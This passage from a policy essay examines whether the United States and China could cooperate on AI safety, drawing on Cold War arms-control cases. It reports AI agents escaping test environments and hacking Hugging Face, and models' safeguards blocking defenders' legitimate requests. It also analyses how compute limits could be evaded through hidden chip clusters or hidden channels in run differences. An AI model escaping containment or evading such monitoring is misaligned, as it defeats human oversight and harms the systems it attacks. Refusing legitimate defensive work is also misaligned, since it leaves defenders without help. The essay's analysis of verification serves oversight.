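Some shared harm also looks necessary, since the only case without it is the convention that Moscow broke. But it is far from sufficient, since Americans and Pakistanis both feared that extremists might get a weapon, and Pakistan still received no locks. The score is also partly circular, because the main evidence that a government accepts that a danger is real is often that it agreed to act on it.

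Timely detection matters when an agreement requires a state to give up something it wants. Reactor operators can ignore a review, and Moscow apparently kept quiet about its false alarm in 1983. Both arrangements lasted anyway because nobody gained much by cheating. The Montreal Protocol survived six years of undetected CFC-11 production partly because the producers were foam makers and their suppliers, whom the Chinese government had reason to stop once the production was discovered.

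Ties between experts helped but were not necessary. American and Soviet naval officers barely knew each other before the talks that led to the Incidents at Sea agreement. Ties mattered most where knowledge was hard to write down, as with warhead safety. Rivals can also build them while working together, as the Apollo-Soyuz engineers did. Keeping an arrangement separate from the rivals' other disputes seems to affect how long it lasts more than whether it begins. Apollo-Soyuz began because relations were good and ended when they soured.

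All of this is weak evidence. The six "no" scores for giving little away fall on exactly the six failures, which would happen about once in 18,564 tries if the scores were assigned at random among the eighteen rows. But anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, and it is easy to see more danger in a disclosure that a government refused. The rows also overlap, since Americans took part in all eighteen and Moscow in fifteen. Even if every answer were a plain yes or no, six conditions could combine in 64 ways, and eighteen cases can cover at most 18 of them.

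Other explanations fit many of the same cases. The most serious is that cooperation depends on rough equality between the rivals, since the Soviet Union in 1946 and China and Pakistan in the 1990s were all far behind the United States. The main exception is 1962, when the United States was well ahead and still described its locks, though it shared only an idea.

The table is least useful for judging how much the state's ability to bind owners matters, because that ability is the same in almost every row. Acton notes that governments have been central even to civilian nuclear power, as owners, funders or licensing authorities. No case involves a dangerous technology whose private owners could defy their government. The American drug companies that resisted biological weapons inspections come closest, but they only had to persuade their government to refuse them.

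## AI safety work that rivals could share, and what it might give away

Jason Matheny has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", a safety technology that you would want your competitor to use. He served on the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, and was founding director of a Georgetown research centre, according to CSET's *AI War Games and the Challenge of China*. He later became president of RAND.

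The nuclear weapons lock that Washington described to Moscow in 1962 was simple enough to explain in one sentence, made a rival that adopted it less dangerous, and didn't help anyone build a better bomb. No AI safety technique clearly meets all three conditions.

### Candidates for an AI lock

The closest match in purpose is protection against theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. If Chinese developers guarded their weights well, criminals would find them harder to steal, and Americans would be safer. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries could agree on standard ways to protect weights while each developer kept its own defences secret, as countries already do with encryption. But such a standard cannot protect models whose developers publish the weights, as several Chinese companies do. An intelligence agency that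 hopes to copy a rival's models also has reason to want them poorly guarded.

The AI control closest in design to a nuclear weapon lock is a chip that stops working without a valid licence. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists licensing and remote kill switches among the controls in recent proposals for AI agreements. An American commander could unlock an American bomb, but a foreign or international authority would control the licence for a Chinese data centre. Pakistani officials feared that American weapon locks would contain hidden kill switches.

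A third candidate is any training method that makes models more likely to do what people intend. A developer could adopt it from a published description, without foreign hardware. But many such methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could help a rival compete.

### Why safety work can help a rival compete

One of the three examples RAND gave in January 2025 is training on human ratings. People score a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that score higher. This works for any values the raters hold, so it can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Communist Party ideology.

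Another example is a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Such a test needs a set of hacking tasks and a way to score the results, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack better.

The last area is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In a few cases, its findings have inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, and American export controls have put Chinese developers in that position.

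RAND also worried that if the Chinese military's AI became safer, the military might trust it more and use it in places where a remaining fault could start a crisis.

For these reasons RAND preferred to share risk management methods, definitions of dangerous capabilities, experience of running a government safety institute, and approaches to incident reporting. Americans might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND thought the United States clearly led in technical safety, so most of that knowledge would have flowed to China.

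RAND saw some truth in the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argued that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories sped up.

The objection is weaker than it looks, and so is the reply. Suppose China would find a technique t months after the Americans. Sharing it at once gives the United States t months of safer Chinese AI, worth b a month, and costs it t months of advantage, worth c a month. The exchange is worth

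t × (b − c).

If b is 2 and c is 3, sharing causes a net loss of 6 when China is six months behind and 1 when it is one month behind. Quick rediscovery therefore reduces the loss but cannot turn it into a gain. Faster progress raises c, as RAND argued, but it probably raises b too, because a month of unsafe AI does more damage when the AI is more capable.

### Four risks in four areas of research

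Bucknall and colleagues compared areas of safety research by asking whether working with a rival on each could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or create an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely if they only confirm a developer's claims | Avoidable if they cover facts both sides know | Possible: chip designs, data-centre security | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance |
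| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing practice | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out security topics | Little, though states may bend standards to suit their companies |
| Shared computers and software | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners might notice | Possible if built on national systems | Misuse or tampering |
| Tests of models | Unlikely, unless developers train towards the test | Possible: ways to draw out a model's full ability | Likely for hacking, unlikely for bias | Access to the models and test systems |

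They judged verification methods and protocols the least challenging areas for cooperation. A verification method confirms something a developer has already claimed, such as how much computation a training run used, and this doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model. Testers are trying to find out something new. They want to see the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

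The main danger in joint work on verification is that one side could plant a flaw and later use it to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. Joint work on protocols carries a milder version of this danger. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have pushed through international telecommunications standards that favour China's side, but consider such misuse the exception.

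The study ranks areas by risk without comparing their benefits, which favors protocols. A document that records what everyone already does gives nothing away, but it may not make anyone much safer. Its good rating for verification applies only to joint research on the tools. Using them to check a real agreement would reveal much more to a rival.

### Finding the chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much computation either could use to train a model. Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking compliance into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and monitoring what the known ones do.

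New chips are the easiest to track, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Chinese chip factories would have to accept the same tracking or stop production.

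*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising verification on existing export controls. An exporter could ask a buyer at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip, to show that the buyer still has it. Auditors could check how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. Both checks are more invasive than comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business. Such trials would test the tools but not the politics of mutual inspection, since nobody inspects the American side under export controls.

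Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for. That could be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000 chips each. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites.

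Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers normally found on much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled machines as a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size.

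Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training achieves 40 per cent of that, N chips reach a limit of L operations in

L / (4 × 10¹⁴ × N) seconds.

The columns below show limits from recent proposals.

| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
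| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

To break the highest limit, a government would need a cluster that is hard to hide, but it could break the lowest in a month with chips that satellites would not detect. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public images. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller clusters, and that a state trying to hide a site might conceal even 100,000 chips.

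The limit would also have to fall over time, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount shrank by a factor of three each year, a limit of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁵ within about four years. Developers are also learning to split training across distant sites with slow connections, so a cheater may not need a single large building.

### Checking what the known chips do

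An inspector could check a declared training run by taking the developer's code and data, repeating parts of the run and comparing the results. That would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so researchers have looked for ways to check the run without revealing them. The same trade-off between verification and secrecy blocked a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963, but cryptography might ease it for AI.

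*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute hashes of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered and can't be used to recover the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computations and checks whether the outputs match.

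The inspector needs surprisingly few samples. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random challenges catch at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record, however much traffic the data centre handles.

A government could hide a back door in a chip, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that concluded no single technique can reliably rule this out against a capable adversary. Their device therefore uses passive glass splitters to copy the light in the cable, so the operator can check that only the agreed hashes reach the inspector.

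Nobody has built the device yet, but its designers think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design relies on someone guarding the building so that no data leaves through another cable or a hidden radio. Repeating an AI computation exactly is also still difficult, so a cheat could hide information in the small differences between runs.

The device would be better at catching leaks of large files than leaks of ideas. A hidden leak of 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to copy out a model with a trillion one-byte weights (8 × 10¹² bits), but less than a minute to send a page of notes on a new training method.

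An agreement that restricted research would therefore need closer inspection. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring developers to submit all the code for training on monitored clusters, and checking their training data for forbidden techniques. If a state did banned research on a small secret cluster but needed a large monitored one for the final training run, inspectors might spot the new method in the code. But they would need access to nearly everything the developer knows about building models.

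When a government tests whether a finished model can help with weapons, the developer wants to protect the model's weights and the government wants to protect its test questions. In principle, the weights and questions could both go into a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that keep the test data private. Rivals would also both have to trust the hardware that runs the environment.

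The largest gap is in the arrangements between governments. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country enforces the rules properly at home. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either should do after finding a violation.

### Ranking the topics by disclosure

| Topic, from least to most disclosed | What the other side learns | What exists now |
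|---|---|---|
| Publishing a test method | Only what everyone can read | Britain and Singapore have released testing software |
| Common definitions and safety frameworks | How the other side judges risk | Companies in both countries have made voluntary commitments |
| Standards for guarding weights | General methods, but no one's actual defences | Proposals, with encryption standards as a model |
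| Joint research on verification tools | How some chips work and where they are weak | Designs and early research |
| Sharing safety training methods | Techniques that may also improve models | Researchers publish many openly |
| Inspecting declared data centres | Numbers of chips, layout, security | Proposals |
| Reviewing training code and data | Most of how a developer builds its models | Proposals |
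| Joint testing of unreleased models | What the newest models can do, and possibly the weights | American and British government institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release |

The least revealing kind of sharing, co-writing papers, already happens without an agreement. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country with the most foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers.

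The exact order is debatable. Joint testing comes last because thorough testers want the model's weights, and anyone with the weights can run the model without its developer. But if testers could only ask the model questions, the developer would reveal less to them than to inspectors in its data centre.

The risk of sharing safety work depends as much on its subject as on the type of cooperation. Publishing a test for biased answers harms nobody, but publishing a set of hacking tasks gives every developer something to train on. Governments could instead keep the tasks private and publish a description of the ability that worries them, along with the score at which a developer should stop.

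American and Chinese testers could examine a model whose weights are already public. Each side would reveal how it tests, but nothing about its unreleased models. The testers would get practice working together, although they would learn little about the models that worry each government most.

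## Whether the conditions hold between the United States and China on frontier AI

The United States and China have so far agreed only to the least revealing kinds of cooperation on AI. They will exchange views on its risks, warn each other of serious incidents, and keep people in command of major military operations. Whether they could go further depends on the six conditions that seemed to separate earlier successes from failures.

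### The official record

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that promise, but China had not.

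Official talks resumed only in 2026. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that Washington had issued no similar statement. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing by mid-September.

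The first session took place in New York, days before Xi's state visit to Washington. It followed a meeting between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the end of Xi's visit, on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents.

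The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," the Trump administration's name for AI. But the Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" instead, as the seventh of eight items. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both promised another exchange by November.

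It is unclear whether that exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when the dialogue would first meet, and she referred him to the Chinese department in charge, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. Bessent had said a week earlier that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the summit as the November round. Neither the Chinese account of the summit nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a separate session.

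Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

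The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but does not mention a military understanding. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

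### A harm both governments accept

Both governments say that AI could harm them. In Shenzhen, Xi called for guarding against its security risks, and in New York, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AI companies have been blunter, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI telling the UN Security Council on 23 September that AI had become a threat to global security.

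Trump has been less consistent. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. He also wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump has also said that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead.

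The two governments may also fear different things. In 1962 American officials feared an accident with a Soviet weapon, and Moscow wanted to avoid one too. In November Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A government that thinks the danger comes from its rival's models has a reason to stay ahead of the rival but little reason to help it.

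Accidents have given both sides some reason to worry. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other systems, Reuters reported in December. But neither government has publicly treated a break-in as a crisis between states. Nothing has yet frightened leaders in both countries the way the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders, and the harm both governments recognize is still mostly a forecast.

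### Help that gives little away

The incident channel meets this condition if each side values the other's warnings about equally, because neither then gains on the other. In that case the channel is worth having however much Washington cares about its lead, which may be why an administration so concerned with winning proposed it.

Bessent also expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That carries more risk, because a good test of hacking ability can also serve as training material for hackers. How much the Americans could lose depends on how far ahead they are. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so China would learn more from technical exchanges than the United States would.

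Bessent said in May that Washington could hold the discussions because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. American interest in talking could fade as China catches up if Bessent is right, but it should grow if the commentators are. The Cold War offers some support for the commentators, since Washington and Moscow cooperated most when they were roughly equal.

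Much American know-how reaches China without any cooperation. One route is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers, so that the weaker model learns to imitate skills that were expensive to develop. The practice is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

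On 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had defended the technique in July as standard. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

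If the American official is right, a careful exchange about test methods would add little to what Chinese developers already learn from products anyone can buy. But the accusation makes any exchange politically harder, as the Cox report did for the nuclear laboratories. An official who believes that Chinese companies are copying American models will suspect the motives behind those companies' technical questions.

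The United States also limits what China can buy. Earlier controls covered chips shipped to China, so Chinese developers rented the same chips in other countries. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

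The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot would expect the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely. The sources may want to show that the controls do harm, but their estimate indicates what Washington believes it would give up by relaxing them. Relaxing the controls was among Xi's main requests in September.

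### Detecting cheating before it pays

The incident channel doesn't limit what either country may build, so a country can cheat only by failing to report an incident. The Shenzhen understanding does set a limit, but compliance would be very hard to check. From outside, a missile launched by software looks the same as one launched by an officer. A human can also be involved in name only. An operator who approves 100 targets an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each, and satellites can't show whether the operator looked at any of them.

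The two countries have made an agreement about hacking before. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies, and they set up a hotline for complaints. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were saying China was breaking its promise. The two sides had not agreed on how to prove who was behind a break-in, so each could dispute the other's account.

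The dispute over distillation has developed just as slowly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of Chinese developers distilling its models, and the American agencies made their accusation 20 months later. A company notices a suspicious pattern of questions only after its model has answered them.

Nearly everything the two governments have discussed therefore lacks a way to detect violations in time. This matters less than it would for a treaty, because neither has yet promised to give up anything it badly wants. It would matter more for a limit on training computation. Inspectors could check parts of such a limit, since large data centres are hard to hide, but neither government has publicly proposed one to the other.

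### Experts who already know each other

Experts from the two countries know one another much better than American and Soviet naval officers did in 1971. Besides the meetings of AI scientists, they hold a long-running unofficial dialogue on AI and international security. Its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, brought together more than 30 people, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, and Da Wei, who directs CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Tsinghua CISS (2025), participants worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". They also discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, which an incident channel needs.

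These people do not run the official talks. The Geneva delegations came from foreign policy and technology offices, but trade negotiators now coordinate the subject on both sides, according to Reuters reporting cited in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trade officials know each other well after many rounds of tariff talks, which helps them pass messages, but they would need specialists to compare methods for testing a model.

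The engineers who train the most capable models have the least official contact. Their employers compete and guard their methods. In November the chip maker Nvidia faced an allegation that Chinese intelligence had got close to its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, which China's foreign ministry called a smear. True or not, such an allegation makes private contact between specialists riskier for their careers, as the Wen Ho Lee case did for American weapons scientists.

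### Owners whom the state can bind

Governments owned the weapons in the Cold War cases, but private companies own nearly all frontier AI, so a government can't report an incident that a company has kept secret. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the leading American models, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the main Chinese developers.

The American government could require AI developers to report to it, as it did under Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used emergency powers over industry to make developers tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 partly fills the gap. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent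 danger. However, that office has no direct channel to the Chinese government.

China can bind its companies more easily. Its AI regulations already require some incident reporting, and rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities. But a government that learns of an incident quickly may still not tell other countries, as Soviet conduct after Chernobyl showed.

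The chip rule shows how much control Washington has over private companies when it chooses to use it. The Commerce Department announced the rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. Some companies are also asking for rules. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. The American government therefore appears to have the power to bind its AI developers but has largely chosen not to use it, which is an easier problem than lacking that power.

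Models with published weights are harder to deal with, because the nuclear agreements were based on the assumption that some state controlled each dangerous object. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese model with published weights to attack an American hospital, Beijing might know no more about the attack than Washington, and the developer could not switch the model off.

### Separation from other quarrels

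The AI channel grew out of trade talks and is still part of them. On 21 September, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the AI discussions as part of the consultations on economic and trade issues, and China's commerce ministry announced them. That may explain why Mao Ning of the foreign ministry could not say when the dialogue would meet. Scholars at Fudan University consider the arrangement practical because the trade teams meet often and have a stable line of communication, but they also expect it to shift the AI talks towards export controls.

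Other disputes did not stop the talks in 2026. Xi came to Washington two weeks after the distillation accusation. The Commerce Department announced the new chip rule three days before he and Trump met in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on the day they met. In the same week, Mao Ning was asked about an AI supply-chain pact that the United States had signed with nine other countries. She objected to "closed, exclusive" circles in AI but added that the two sides were in touch about the summit, according to China News Service (2026). Bessent said the spying allegation about Nvidia's former chief executive never came up at Shenzhen.

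However, a year of good relations is a weak test of these conditions. Both leaders wanted the 2026 summits to succeed, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The tariff truce was still unsettled after Shenzhen, and officials left it for Miami. If it collapses, the teams that handle AI will be the same ones that have just fallen out over tariffs. Xi also repeated in Shenzhen that the United States should avoid major setbacks over Taiwan, the dispute over which Beijing has most often cut military contacts.

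The Incidents at Sea agreement survived bad years partly because naval officers ran it and met every year regardless of diplomatic relations. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a technical office on each side, with meetings on their own schedule. In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Chinese list of outcomes kept the memorandum separate from the AI channel. That separation might protect each from trouble in the other, but it leaves unclear which one would carry news of a military AI accident.

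### Reporting a break-in under the rules of 1971 and 1986

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers around the world. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the Security Council that his team had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The team fought off the attack with an open Chinese model instead.

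Chinese companies publish many of their own models on Hugging Face, so Beijing had some reason to want to know about such an event. The table compares two older reporting duties with what the governments have announced about the incident channel.

| | Modelled on the 1971 accidents agreement | Modelled on the 1986 nuclear convention | The incident channel as announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The government whose system was involved | The government of the country where the accident began | Either government, but not who would staff the line or how companies would tell it |
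| Threshold | An unexplained event that could lead to war | Harm that has crossed a border or may cross one | A "serious" incident, undefined |
| How fast | Immediately | "Forthwith" | Promptly, with no deadline |
| What the message contains | Not fixed | Time, place, cause, likely course, protective steps | Undefined |
| What the receiver must do | Not fixed | Nothing, though the IAEA passes the notice on | Undefined |

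Under the 1971 rule, Washington would probably not have reported the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was likely to mistake an attack on an American company for an act of war against China. If the same agent had broken into a Chinese power grid or military network, the incident would have met the rule's threshold for reporting.

Under the 1986 rule, Washington probably would have had to report it, because harm at a company that hosts files for users everywhere may reach other countries. But a great many ordinary computer faults would meet the same test, and if every one of them produced a message, the staff receiving them might miss the serious ones. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and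 incident channel*, found no definition of such incidents in the White House's announcement.

In either case, the company would know before the government did. Under the California law, it could take up to 15 days to tell a state office, and that office would not have to tell the Treasury. Unlike fallout, which disperses, an agent can keep breaking into systems during that time.

Under the 1986 convention, a government reporting a reactor accident sends data such as the size of the release and the weather, which help its neighbours and reveal almost nothing sensitive. A useful warning about an escaped AI agent would be more sensitive, because it would describe the software flaws the agent used. If nobody has fixed those flaws, the rival's hackers could use them in attacks. If the warning leaves them out, the rival's own systems stay exposed. One possible compromise is to report the flaws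 first to the companies that can fix them, and to tell the other government only which products to switch off.

A government would also have to decide whether to report when it could stay silent. Suppose that reporting costs it e in embarrassment, that being found out costs it E, and that the rival will find out with probability q. Reporting is the better choice if

qE > e.

With e = 2 and E = 10, the government should report if the chance of discovery is above one in five. The chance may well be higher than that if an agent has reached a Chinese company's servers, because the company can examine its own machines. It is probably lower if the agent got loose only within American systems. Moscow faced much the same choice about whether to report its false alarm in 1983.

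Then the receiver has to believe the message. Suppose that Beijing finds an American agent in a Chinese network and thinks it equally likely to be an accident or an attack. Washington says that it was an accident. If Washington would say so in 90 per cent of real accidents and also in 30 per cent of deliberate attacks, the chance that it was an accident rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

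If Washington would give the same excuse for 80 per cent of its attacks, the chance rises only to 0.53, and Beijing learns almost nothing from the message. The two countries routinely hack each other and seldom admit it, so this second case may be closer to the truth. The message would be more convincing if it came with evidence, such as the company's records of the test. It would also be more convincing if it arrived before Beijing had noticed anything, because an attacker has no reason to point out an intrusion that the victim has missed.

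### Advocates and sceptics of an agreement

Amodei made the most ambitious proposal at the Security Council. He wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments and, after that, a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

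The United States and the Soviet Union took these steps in a different order. They had a hotline and a duty to report accidents years before either let inspectors in, because warnings require little trust. A ban on making biological weapons with AI would also be a difficult place to start verification because, as with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, much would depend on what a scientist intended. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly and colleagues recommend the smaller step of getting both governments to talk regularly before they need to.

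The companies stand to gain from the rules they want. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet requirements for extensive testing and verification, and that both Amodei and Altman sell closed models. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told the same meeting that the larger danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. DuPont's interest in selling substitutes did not make it wrong about CFCs, but a similar interest among AI companies is a reason to check whether a safety rule would also shut out smaller competitors.

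Officials in Washington object to global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before Xi arrived, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. There is a reasonable case for their position. A global body would give votes to governments that build no frontier models, and the United States, which leads, would give up more freedom than any other country. If China then broke the rules in secret, Americans who had kept them would be worse off than before.

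That case is a strong argument against an authority like the one in the Baruch Plan, but a weak one against a channel between two governments. None of the crisis arrangements between Washington and Moscow put either government under an international authority. The officials' position is harder to reconcile with joint testing or limits on training, because either would require some way to check what American companies do. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

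Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that China instead wanted a fair global system centred on the UN, and would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026). In July China launched its own organisation for AI cooperation, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

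The suspicion behind that remark has some basis. Bessent describes an American lead as a safety measure, and the chip rule that protects the lead took effect on the day he was in Shenzhen promoting talks about shared risk. Beijing has difficulty telling safety measures from containment, as Moscow did with the Baruch Plan. China's talk of human control and fair rules also serves its own interests, because it lets Beijing appear responsible without giving up much and attracts countries that resent American export controls.

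The incident channel is poorly suited to containment because it would give both governments the same duties. Chip controls bind only one side, and they may be becoming less effective. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they may buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. He thought their chips were many years behind. The commentators in Asia Times expected further restrictions to speed up that work. If they are right, Washington will have less to offer in exchange for a wider agreement. Inspectors would also lose the simplest way to count China's chips, which is to track them from a handful of foreign factories.
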